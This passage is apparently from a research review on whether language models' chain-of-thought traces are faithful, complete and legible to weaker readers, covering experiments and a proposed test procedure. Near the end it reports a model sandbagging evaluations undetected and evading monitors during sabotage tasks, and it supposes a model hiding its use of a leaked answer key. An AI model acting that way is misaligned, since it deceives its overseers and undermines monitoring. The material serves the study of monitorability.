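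On all eight datasets, adding a mistake to the reasoning had more effect than cutting the reasoning short, probably because the model could be misled by text it did not need. The mistake test therefore shows whether the model takes account of its written reasoning, while the cutting test better shows whether it could have answered without the part that was removed.

Lanham and colleagues also looked for reasoning hidden in the text. To test whether the model was using the extra length to compute something it didn't write down, they replaced the trace with rows of dots, and accuracy did not rise. They also had another model reword the trace, in case the exact phrasing encoded hidden information. Accuracy stayed about the same. These results are reassuring about that model, but it predates the heavy reinforcement learning that produced today's reasoning models.

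On seven of the eight sets, a 13-billion-parameter model more often changed its answer after writing a trace than the 175-billion-parameter model did. A more capable model may therefore depend less on its traces for the same questions, which complicates experiments that use the strongest available model to write traces for a weak reader.

An unchanged answer does not prove that a trace is unfaithful, because a model could settle on an answer early and then accurately explain why. Lanham and colleagues make this point and concede that they could not independently observe the model's real reasoning to compare it with the text. Later work has sometimes been less careful. One of the metrics in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) replaces the whole trace with three dots and counts it as unfaithful whenever the answer stays the same. That would penalise a model that used its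 written steps but could also have reached the answer without them.

### Answers settled before the text shows it

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, repeated the cutting test on two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B, and added a look inside them. At each point in a trace, they predicted the model's final answer in three ways:

- A *probe*, a small classifier trained on the model's internal activations, picked one of the four options.
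- The model itself had to answer at once.
- Gemini 2.5 Flash read the question and the trace so far, and either named the answer the model had settled on or said that it could not tell.

On MMLU-Redux, a corrected set of exam questions that mostly require recall, the first two methods were accurate almost from the start, while Gemini could not identify the answer until much later. The traces read as if the model were still working towards a conclusion that was already available inside it. Boppana and colleagues call this *performative* reasoning.

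On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three methods started much lower than on MMLU-Redux and improved at more similar rates. For R1, the gap between how fast the probe and Gemini improved over the trace was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, the gaps differed less, at 0.435 and 0.227, so some of its reasoning on the harder questions may also have been performative.

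Gemini's caution may explain part of the gap. It was allowed to say that it could not tell, to discourage it from solving the question itself, and it may have done so even when the text already favoured one answer. But caution can't explain why the models could stop early. Ending each trace as soon as the probe was confident saved up to 80% of the text on MMLU-Redux and 30% on GPQA-Diamond, with similar accuracy.

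Even the MMLU-Redux traces may contain genuine signs of doubt, since backtracking and sudden realisations appeared almost only in traces where the probe also found a large shift in the model's leaning. The evidence was inconsistent on whether the two happened at the same moment, so a reader who sees "wait" in a trace can't assume that the answer changed there.

### Which steps change the outcome

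A trace can be necessary as a whole and still contain long stretches that make no difference. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured the importance of each step and then tested whether a reader could pick out the important ones. Their method, from September 2026, goes like this:

1. Split the trace into steps at the blank lines.
2. Just before a step, have the author finish the problem 50 times, and record how often it reaches its original final answer.
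3. Do the same just after the step.
4. Subtract the first proportion from the second. The result is the step's importance, which the paper calls its *self-advantage*.

In one geometry problem, a step where the model considered whether it had made an error in the problem setup had no effect. A similar-looking step, where it considered whether the error was in the coordinates of point A, led it to a wrong sign and raised the chance of reaching its final answer from about 52% to 94%.

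The researchers called a step consequential if they were at least 95% sure that it had changed the chance by more than 10 percentage points. Only about 2% of steps qualified in their main set of traces, which Qwen3-1.7B wrote without its extended thinking mode.

Du and colleagues asked four models to rate the importance of every step from the text alone. The best, Qwen3.6-27B, did better than chance, but its score was a ninth of the highest achievable score. That maximum is below a perfect score because 50 reruns give only an estimate of importance. They found the maximum by using half of the reruns to predict the labels calculated from the other half.

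They then trained the same four models for this task. The score is higher when a ranking puts consequential steps near the top, and a random ranking would get about 0.02. The trained models scored 0.28 to 0.30 on problems from the sets they had trained on when the trace ended in a wrong answer, about half the ceiling of 0.6. When the trace ended in a right answer, they scored only 0.065 to 0.10, against a ceiling of 0.51 to 0.64.

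Some of the model's success on traces with wrong answers may be superficial, because the consequential step is often the one that states the answer, which is easy to spot. In traces with right answers, the model has to find the point where the solution was reached, and the text seems to give little sign of it.

After training, larger readers did not do much better than smaller ones, and the 1.7-billion-parameter model did about as well as the 27-billion-parameter one. All of these readers were at least as large as the model that wrote the reasoning, and most were far larger, so weak readers can't explain the difficulty. This fits with the finding that people did badly at picking out the sentences a model depended on.

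Like the deletion test in the study of human readers, this measure can miss a logically essential step. If the model writes an equivalent step in every rerun, the original step scores zero even if the model could not answer without it.

With thinking mode on, the share of responses likely to be right from the first step rose from 24% to 61%. Du and colleagues conclude that more problems were effectively solved before the response began. The same caution applies here, because every rerun writes a new trace before answering. A high chance of success at the start shows that the model reliably reaches the right answer, but only forcing it to answer at that point could show that it already had the answer.

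Du and colleagues also tested their measure by putting a hint in the prompt, which is known to produce unfaithful traces. They used 100 accounts of personal disputes in which most people judged the narrator to be in the wrong, and added a hint suggesting the opposite. Qwen3-1.7B, now in thinking mode, gave the suggested verdict 95% of the time with the hint and 37% without it. The share of traces with at least one consequential step fell from 58% without the hint to 15% with it. The hint had apparently decided most of the verdicts, and the moral reasoning that followed had very little effect on them.

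### Right answers with invalid steps

Checking whether a trace is a valid derivation usually requires judgement. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, avoided this by using iGSM, a program that generates artificial grade-school word problems and records exactly which quantities each step needs. They trained small models of 124 million parameters from scratch on problems with up to 15 operations and tested them on problems with up to 23.

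In a typical problem, each manatee has 18 ilea (part of the gut), a salt marsh has 3 more manatees than each manatee has ilea, and each manatee has as many salivary glands as the marsh has manatees. The task is to find the marsh's total number of organs using arithmetic modulo 23, which keeps only the remainder after dividing by 23. The marsh has 21 manatees, each with 21 glands and 18 ilea. Each manatee therefore has 39 organs, or 16 modulo 23, and the total is 21 × 16, or 14 modulo 23.

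The checker is a program that applies four tests:

- The trace must define every quantity before using it.
- Each step must use exactly the inputs that the problem requires.
- The arithmetic must be right.
- The last step must define the quantity in the question.

The second test catches wrong steps that still produce the right number. If the model adds the number of manatees to the number of ilea when it should add the number of glands, it still gets 16, because there are 21 manatees and 21 glands. But the checker ignores whether a step adds or multiplies its inputs, so it can pass a trace with a wrong answer.

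The researchers ran 4,096 problems at each level of difficulty on a model that had trained only on valid traces.

| Operations | Right answers | Right answers with an invalid trace | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 4,047 | 20 | 0.5% |
| 20 | 3,410 | 256 | 7.5% |
| 23 | 2,376 | 750 | 31.6% |

Of the 750 invalid traces on the hardest problems, 352 did not follow the expected format. But 384 passed every test that uses the trace alone and failed only when compared with the problem. Nearly all of these had a step with the wrong inputs. A reader who checked the arithmetic line by line would have accepted them.

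Some of the right answers must be luck. Because there are only 23 possible results and multiplying by zero always gives zero, a model that always answered 0 would be right about 15% of the time. The rise from 0.5% to 31.6% still suggests that traces can become unreliable faster than answers do on problems harder than those in training.

The team also trained models on deliberately bad traces, including one model on traces from different problems. That model answered 81.7% of problems within the training range correctly, while writing fluent calculations about quantities the problem did not mention. A model trained to give only the answer got 87.6%, so the mismatched traces did not improve accuracy.

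Other models learned from traces whose opening sentences had their words and symbols jumbled together. With the first 30% of sentences jumbled, the model solved 74.9% of 15-operation problems, compared with 24.7% for the model that wrote no trace. No jumbled trace passed the checker. The model may have used the values in the jumbled part, but much of the benefit could have come from the later sentences, which were intact. Nobody tested the model with the jumbled part removed.

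Puduppully and colleagues say they did not measure faithfulness. An invalid trace might accurately record faulty reasoning that happened to reach the right answer. Their models are also very small, and they warn against applying the percentages to leading systems.

### Garbled text that may still be used

Jose's *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* raises the opposite possibility, that a model reasons in text nobody can read. He gave 14 models GPQA-Diamond questions with the answer options removed. Of the ten reasoning models, all except Anthropic's Claude models sometimes wrote passages of near-gibberish before returning to clear prose for the final answer.

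To test whether the gibberish mattered, Jose had GPT-4o rate successive chunks of traces from one of the models, QwQ, for illegibility. He cut each trace where the rating reached 6 and made QwQ answer immediately. His paper reports a 53% fall in accuracy, and his forum post reports a 36% increase in incorrect answers.

The 53% fall is almost certainly relative. A fall of 53 percentage points would require QwQ to have started above 53%, but R1, a much larger model, got only about 40% of such questions fully right. If both of Jose's figures are relative, and we ignore partly correct answers, QwQ's accuracy fell from roughly 40% to 19%.

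That is a large effect, but the gibberish may not be the cause. One reply to the post gives the example of a model that adds 43, 29, 86 and 12 and scatters the word "marinade" between the sums. Cutting the trace at the first "marinade" lowers accuracy because it removes two of the additions, even though the word contributes nothing. Jose's test removed everything after the cut, legible or not, and didn't let QwQ finish. He got similar results with chunks a tenth of the size, but smaller chunks don't remove the problem.

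The same critic expected a model to lose less than 3 points if someone deleted only the nonsense and retrained the model to work without it. Jose expected a larger loss, partly because capable models could not reliably tell which words were nonsense. Neither has run the experiment.

Jose also sampled 100 traces from QwQ for each question to see whether its clearer attempts were more often right. They were on some questions but were less often right on others, and the average correlation was close to zero (0.061). This suggests that garbled reasoning is no better than plain reasoning, but it does not show whether QwQ uses the garbled parts. According to another reply, QwQ did better when given its more illegible traces, but the effect disappeared after controlling for length.

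A more basic objection is that some of the gibberish may have come from faulty servers. Jose accessed R1 through a company that hosts open models. In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist ran the same code on the same 100 questions through a different host. Average illegibility fell from about 4.3 to 2.3, and no trace scored above 5. The share of wrong answers also fell, from 40.3% to 28.8%. On the questions where the original traces were least legible, it fell from 78% to 48%.

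Jose replied that he found this convincing and that his paper lacked good evidence for some of its claims. He thought the results for Qwen models, which include QwQ, were less likely to be affected, but he wasn't confident. An April 2026 forum post, *What counts as illegible reasoning?*, also describes difficulty reproducing the behaviour in open models and limits to using language models to grade it. The QwQ result is therefore suggestive at best. Some models may still rely on text that people can't follow, and Jose points to stranger examples from OpenAI's o3.

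### Four combinations

The evidence can be sorted by whether people or models can read the text and whether the author used it.

| | Author used it | Author did not use it |
|---|---|---|
| Readable | R1 on GPQA-Diamond, where the text and the probe moved together (Boppana and colleagues) | R1 on MMLU-Redux, where the answer was available almost from the start (Boppana and colleagues) |
| Hard to read | Possibly QwQ's garbled traces (Jose) and partly jumbled iGSM traces (Puduppully and colleagues) | Probably fully jumbled iGSM traces, which left accuracy at 66.6%, below the 87.6% with no trace (Puduppully and colleagues) |

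The bottom row is much less certain than the top one because no experiment in it removed only the unreadable text from a trace.

A weaker reader can help distinguish readable text from unreadable text, since it should do better with readable text, although it may also fail because the problem is too hard. It cannot, in general, show whether the model used the reasoning in the text. For example, R1's traces on recall questions and on graduate science questions could both lead a small model to the right answer.

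Readers have reason to doubt that a trace is the reasoning the model used only when it does not fit the problem or the model's answer. A reader with the original problem would notice a trace about an unrelated subject. A trace that leads a competent reader to a different answer from the model's is also suspect. But a sound argument for an answer the model already had contains no such mismatch. To find those cases, a researcher has to cut the trace and ask the model again.

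## How to tell an incomplete trace from an incapable reader

When a small model can't finish a strong model's trace, the trace may be missing steps, or the small model may be too weak to use a complete one. Either problem can lead to the same wrong answer. Each experiment on weaker readers ruled out some explanations and left others open.

### What the experiments controlled for

The table compares five of them. "Test of the author" means that the researchers changed a trace and checked whether its author's output changed.

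| Experiment | No-trace baseline | Answers stated in the text | Range of readers | Test of the author |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirchner and colleagues | Assumed too low to matter | Left in, because readers had to judge them | Verifiers from a ten-thousandth of the author's computation up to equal | No |
| Cheng and colleagues | Measured | Located | Four models | No |
| Pal and colleagues | Measured | Deleted | Five models | No |
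| Roytburg and colleagues | Not subtracted | Compared with the score | Three models | No |
| Levy and colleagues | Guessing rate of 25% | Not relevant to the task | People only | Yes |

None of these studies has every control. Lanham et al. and Boppana et al. carefully tested the models that wrote the traces, but they weren't studying weaker readers. When a weak model failed to follow a trace, nobody had checked whether the model that wrote it needed the written steps itself.

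A measured baseline can still be wrong if it uses a different reading condition from the test. The four readers used by Cheng and colleagues solved between 8.12% and 61.88% of the ZebraLogic puzzles with their own full reasoning. Under force-answer with none of the trace, all four had similarly low accuracy, presumably because they couldn't reason first. Subtracting 61.88% from Qwen3-1.7B's force-answer score would therefore hide most of the help it got from the trace.

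Cheng and colleagues also gave all four readers the same portions of the same traces, so any difference in accuracy had to come from the readers. Under force-answer, with Qwen3-4B as the author, three patterns appeared:

- On AIME, the readers' accuracy rose almost in step. What the text contained at each point mattered much more than which model read it.
- On MMLU-Pro, the readers were already apart before the trace began and kept roughly the same order until near the end. Much of their success came from what they knew beforehand.
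- On ZebraLogic, they started level and separated as later portions arrived. They differed in how well they used the same text.

The best sign that a reader is too weak is that another reader with the same starting accuracy does better with the same text, as happened on ZebraLogic. Matching curves, as on AIME, are harder to interpret, because they show that none of the four readers could do more with the text, but a much stronger reader might.

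Roytburg and colleagues instead gave the same small readers traces from twelve different models. They used only problems that all twelve had solved, so no model could look more legible because it had solved easier ones. If a reader repeatedly solves a problem with one model's trace and repeatedly fails with another's, it is capable of solving that problem with suitable text. The trace that failed must lack something this reader needs, or contain something that misleads it. They ranked the twelve models by average results and did not make this comparison problem by problem.

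The rankings produced by the two main readers, Phi-3-Mini and Llama-3.2-1B, correlated at 0.91, and those from a stronger third reader, OLMo-3-7B, correlated with theirs at between 0.80 and 0.96. The rankings therefore probably do not reflect one model's quirks. But this agreement does not show why a reader failed on a particular trace, because three small models could all fail at the same omitted step or all lack the same fact.

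Roytburg and colleagues also checked whether leakage explained their results by correlating transfer utility with the first appearance of the answer. The correlations were −0.12 for competition maths, −0.24 for graduate science and −0.27 for law-school logic questions, and the researchers describe the two as decoupled. But if the measure is how far into the trace the answer appears, a negative correlation means that authors' traces tended to help more when they stated the answer sooner. Leakage would also produce a negative correlation, although the effect here is weak.

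### Complete for which reader?

Emmons and colleagues illustrate their coverage score with a right triangle whose shorter sides are 3 and 4. The task is to find the longest side. They instruct their judge to score possible traces like this, out of 4:

| Trace | Legibility | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Names the Pythagorean theorem and works from √(3² + 4²) to 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Works from √(3² + 4²) to 5 without naming the theorem | 4 | 3 |
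| Only computes √25 = 5 | 4 | 2 |

A trace that uses the Pythagorean theorem without naming it can be complete for one reader and incomplete for another. An adult who remembers the theorem can follow every step, while a child who hasn't learned it may do all the arithmetic without understanding why the sides are squared.

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) formalizes this idea. Its opening example is an encrypted message about an enemy's plans. In Claude Shannon's standard theory of information, the message contains as much information about the plans as the plain text would, because an eavesdropper with unlimited computation could decrypt it. A real eavesdropper has limited computation and can learn almost nothing from it.

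To capture the difference, they define information relative to a class of readers, *V*. Each member of the class is a function *f* that takes a text *x*, or no text at all (∅), and assigns a probability to every possible answer *y*. Its loss is −log *f*[*x*](*y*), which is zero if it gave the correct answer a probability of 1 and grows as that probability falls. Then:

- *H*ᵥ(*Y* | ∅) is the lowest average loss that any member of the class can achieve without the text.
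- *H*ᵥ(*Y* | *X*) is the lowest average loss that any member can achieve with it.
- *I*ᵥ(*X* → *Y*) = *H*ᵥ(*Y* | ∅) − *H*ᵥ(*Y* | *X*) is the *usable information*.

A reader of a trace normally has the problem too, so the test should measure what the trace adds to the problem. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes a conditional version of usable information for such cases. It is the reader class's best loss when predicting the answer from the problem alone, minus its best loss when predicting it from both the problem and the trace.

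Suppose a question has four options and a small reader without the trace can do no better than assign each a probability of 25%. Its loss is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. With the trace, it can put 50% on the right option, which reduces the loss to 1 bit, so the trace contains 1 bit of usable information for this reader. If a fuller version of the trace let it put 100% on the right option, that version would contain 2 bits.

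A well-posed maths problem already determines its answer, so a trace contains no usable information for a reader with unlimited computation. Traces are useful only because real readers have limited computation.

Processing a text can also increase its usable information, and Xu and colleagues give decryption as an example. This differs from information in Shannon's sense, where nothing computed from a message can contain more information about the answer than the message itself. Similarly, writing out the omitted steps of a proof may teach a small model a lot, even though a reader with unlimited computing power would learn nothing from the added lines.

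A stronger class of readers doesn't always get more usable information from a text. Xu and colleagues prove that enlarging the class can only lower its best losses, with or without the text. Usable information is the difference between those two losses, and it can grow or shrink. A very strong reader may gain almost nothing from a trace because it could solve the problem without it.

Usable information can't be negative in this theory, because each class must include the option of ignoring the text. Real models don't reliably ignore unhelpful text. In the experiment by Pal and colleagues, GPT-OSS-20B did worse with a weaker model's traces than with none. A per-item version of the measure can be negative, and *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) interprets a negative value as a sign that the model would do better by ignoring the input. Calculating this value for each problem could identify traces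 that mislead a reader.

The largest gap between the theory and the experiments is that usable information depends on the best that a class of readers can do, but most experiments test one small model with one prompt. If that model fails, it might have succeeded with another prompt or some practice with the author's style. To get closer to the definition, researchers could train one copy of the small model on problems with traces and another on the same problems without them, then compare the two on new problems.

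That would take a lot of data. Xu and colleagues show that the error in estimating usable information shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of examples, but grows with the range of predictors allowed. A small language model can be trained into a very wide range of predictors, so a benchmark of a few hundred problems would probably be too small.

A stated answer also counts as a very large amount of usable information. The theory defines completeness relative to a reader, but it does not distinguish reasoning from copying the answer.

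### Scoring coverage with a model judge

Emmons and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, separate the two explanations more directly by scoring each trace from 0 to 4 on both legibility and coverage. High coverage with low legibility suggests that the steps are there but the reader can't follow the language. The reverse suggests that the text is clear but steps are missing. The judge is a strong model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, told to imagine a typical person reading without help.

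For coverage, 0 means the trace contains none of the necessary steps, 2 means it lacks several important ones, and 4 means it contains them all. Wrong turns don't lower this score either. In one of the triangle examples, the trace contains a correct derivation of 5, followed by a statement that this is wrong and a calculation of 2.92 using "Newton's law of triangles". The model then answers 5. The trace gets full marks on both scores because the correct derivation is present and readable. A weak reader that had to answer from the end of the trace might well give 2.92.

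Emmons and colleagues tuned the judge's instructions on variants of a single trace, about balancing a chemical equation, until its scores matched the ones they had chosen, so those variants can't also serve as an independent test. They also checked the judge more broadly by damaging traces that had led to correct answers on difficult questions. When they encoded the text, replaced words with nonsense or switched language every few words, the legibility score fell to between 0 and 50% of the maximum. When they deleted paragraphs or an important step, the coverage score fell significantly, while legibility often stayed high.

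The judge can therefore detect fairly crude damage. Deleting a paragraph tends to leave later lines referring to something that is no longer there. A step the author never wrote down is probably harder to notice, because its absence may not leave such a gap.

The researchers then scored five author models on problems from Humanity's Last Exam, GPQA Diamond, AIME and the ARC-AGI puzzles, using only correct responses. They repeated the scoring with Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge. The figures are percentages of the maximum score.

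| Author | Legibility | Coverage | Coverage with Flash as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.81 | 99.38 | 99.49 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.94 | 97.89 | 98.00 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 99.71 | 96.71 | 96.20 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.20 | 98.14 | 96.95 |
| Qwen3-235B | 97.33 | 95.27 | 94.04 |

Emmons and colleagues consider the differences between the models that wrote the traces mostly negligible. But a set of traces with an average this high can still include a fair number of incomplete ones. Qwen3's 95.27% is 3.81 out of 4, so it lost 0.19 points per trace on average. That could mean that 19% of its traces lost one point, or that about 5% scored zero. The judge noted real gaps in some traces. Qwen3 sometimes guessed at a crucial step and hid the guess, or claimed to remember intermediate results from textbooks, and R1 occasionally left out most of the calculations.

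The second judge was meant to rule out favouritism towards Gemini 2.5 Pro's own traces, but both judges are Gemini models, so they could still favour traces from Gemini models in general.

The judge's strength is the more serious problem. Emmons and colleagues acknowledge that its capabilities implicitly determine which steps a trace can skip and still get the top score. They also argue that measuring how well a human could monitor a trace gives a lower bound on its monitorability, since an AI monitor might understand text that people can't. This argument would be more convincing if people had done the scoring, because a strong model could easily overestimate what people can follow.

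Two of the models that wrote those traces, R1 and GPT-OSS-120B, also appear in the ranking by Roytburg and colleagues. The judge scored R1 only 1.4 points higher than GPT-OSS-120B for coverage. In the ranking, which is based on small readers, a version of R1 came third out of twelve for transfer utility and GPT-OSS-120B came tenth (eleventh in the paper's text). The comparison is loose because the two studies used mostly different problems and R1's much longer traces may have helped it. Still, it fits the concern that gaps that barely affect a strong judge's score can seriously hinder a small model.

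### Adding the missing steps

Researchers could add the steps that may be missing and see whether the reader improves, instead of asking a judge whether the trace is complete. In this *expansion test*, a strong model receives the problem and the trace and inserts new lines without changing the existing ones. For the trace that only computes √25 = 5, it would add the Pythagorean theorem and the lines that get from 3 and 4 to 25. The small reader then tries the problem again.

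Recent evidence suggests the test would be worth running. In *Capable yet Parsimonious*, Luo, Ren and colleagues (2026) found that compact traces from one frontier model, GPT-6 Astra, gave strong readers almost the full benefit but weaker ones only part of it. Some readers failed to give an answer even when the text stated it. The researchers predict that writing out the implicit steps would restore most of the benefit for weak readers and make little difference to strong ones, but they have not tested this.

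According to Luo and colleagues, OpenAI has described the reasoning of its model Astra as shorter, with a reduced "propensity and necessity for verbalizing its reasoning". If newer models write less because they have less need to, such gaps will become more common and will affect weak readers first.

The expansion test needs two controls. The first is a version of each trace padded with the same amount of extra text, which only restates existing lines. This is needed because a longer text may help a small model even if the new lines add nothing. The second control is a strong reader, which should try both the expanded and padded versions. If expansion raises its accuracy as much as the small reader's, the inserted lines probably added new ideas or corrected mistakes instead of spelling out routine steps.

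### A test procedure

Together, the controls form a six-step procedure. Researchers have tried the first four steps at least in part, but never all four on the same traces. The last two steps are proposals.

1. Cut each trace and make the author answer at once. Keep the problems on which its answer depends on the text. Lanham and colleagues and Boppana and colleagues did this cutting to study authors.
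2. Measure what each reader can do without the trace, in the same reading condition and with the same number of attempts. Cheng and colleagues and Pal and colleagues measured baselines, but a reader in the former's experiment got more chances with the trace than without it.
3. Delete the stated answer. Pal and colleagues did this, and Cheng and colleagues located the answer instead.
4. Give the same traces to readers of different strength, and give the same readers traces from different authors. Cheng and colleagues and Roytburg and colleagues did these separately.
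5. Run the expansion test on the traces without their answers.
6. Give the reader a list of the background facts it would need, with the original trace and then on its own.

Deleting the stated answer can also remove some of the working, so researchers could instead replace the answer with a wrong one and change nothing else. A reader that repeats the wrong answer was probably copying, while one that gives the right answer must have got it from the reasoning or worked it out independently. None of the experiments on long traces described here did this.

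### An invented example

All the numbers in this example are invented. An author scores 95% on a set of problems. A small reader scores 20% without the trace and 45% with it, and a medium reader goes from 40% to 85%. The recovered shares are:

- small reader: (45 − 20) ÷ (95 − 20) = 0.33
- medium reader: (85 − 40) ÷ (95 − 40) = 0.82

It looks as if the medium reader can follow the traces and the small one can't. The table shows how two of the tests could change that interpretation.

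| Test | Accuracy afterwards | Recovered share | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the stated answer (medium reader) | 85% | 0.82 | It was using the reasoning |
| Delete the stated answer (medium reader) | 45% | 0.09 | It was mostly copying |
| Write out omitted steps (small reader) | 80% | 0.80 | The gap was in the text, for this reader |
| Write out omitted steps (small reader) | 45% | 0.33 | The reader is too weak, or lacks something other than steps |

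Testers should remove the final answer from the traces before adding any missing steps. If the medium reader was mostly copying, the traces must usually have stated the answer, and the small reader scored only 45% even though it could usually have copied the answer too. Missing steps can't explain that score, because a reader doesn't need them to copy a number. The small reader must have failed to find the answer or to recognise it as the answer. If someone then expanded the traces with the answers still in them, the small reader might reach 80% because the new lines made the answer easier to spot.

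On 200 problems, a measured score of 45% has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points either way. The medium reader's 45% without the stated answer would therefore not be clearly better than its 40% baseline, but the small reader's rise from 45% to 80% would be far too large to be due to chance.

Real results would probably be mixed. If the small reader's accuracy rose to 60%, some traces may have lacked steps, while other problems may have been too hard for the reader even with the added lines. Average accuracy doesn't separate these cases, so researchers would need to sample each problem many times and see which ones the reader solved only after the lines were added.

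### Where the procedure can fail

A stronger reader may solve the problem without relying on the trace. The medium reader could already solve 40% of the problems unaided. If a reader could solve 90% unaided and the trace's author could solve 95%, the gap to recover would be only 5 points. A single point of luck would then change the recovered share by 0.2, making it nearly meaningless. Researchers could keep only the problems that a reader fails without the trace, but they would have to remeasure the baseline on those, because some of the failures would be bad luck.

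The model that writes the expansion may also solve the problem itself. Given a poor trace, a strong model could insert its own complete solution, and the small reader's improvement would then not be evidence of what the original trace contained. One check is to have the same strong model write a solution without seeing the trace. If that solution helps the small reader just as much, the original trace contributed little.

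When a reader lacks the facts it needs, the trace can seem to be missing steps. Roytburg and colleagues also had small monitors judge finished traces. The results on GPQA's graduate science questions were inconclusive, which they attribute to missing facts. Expanding a trace may supply those facts along with the steps, which raises the reader's accuracy and makes the original trace look incomplete even if the reader only lacked knowledge. Giving the reader the original trace with a separate list of facts helps to distinguish the two problems. If this works as well as the expanded trace, the reader lacked knowledge but could follow the steps.

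Even a list of facts can give too much away. On the AIME problem about the square root of 31 × 30 × 29 × 28 + 1, the useful "fact" is an identity that reduces the problem to simple arithmetic, so a reader that had it would hardly need a trace. Mixing in irrelevant facts would make the list less of a hint, and giving the reader the list without the trace would show how much of a hint remained. In some cases there may be no sensible line between a fact and a step. For example, a reader who hasn't learned the Pythagorean theorem as a fact would need several steps to prove it.

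The expanded steps may also be ones that the author never took. If a model has memorised that 17 × 24 is 408 and writes only the answer, an expansion will include a correct multiplication that the model never did. The small reader's improvement would show that the text was incomplete for that reader, but not that the author did the multiplication internally. Testing at the start whether the author depends on its trace reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, because a model may depend on the trace as a whole and still have filled one gap from memory or by a different method.

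This matters most when the trace omits something a supervisor would want to know. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could underperform on evaluations undetected and could sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors during sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no sign of messages hidden inside ordinary text, and reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to break safety and security restrictions overall.

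Having a strong model fill the gaps in a trace would be a poor way to detect that the trace omits the real source of the answer. Suppose the model that wrote the trace found a leaked answer key and didn't mention it. The strong model, given only the problem and the trace, would most likely fill the gap with a legitimate derivation. The small reader would then succeed, just as it would if the trace had only skipped some routine algebra, so the result wouldn't distinguish the two cases.
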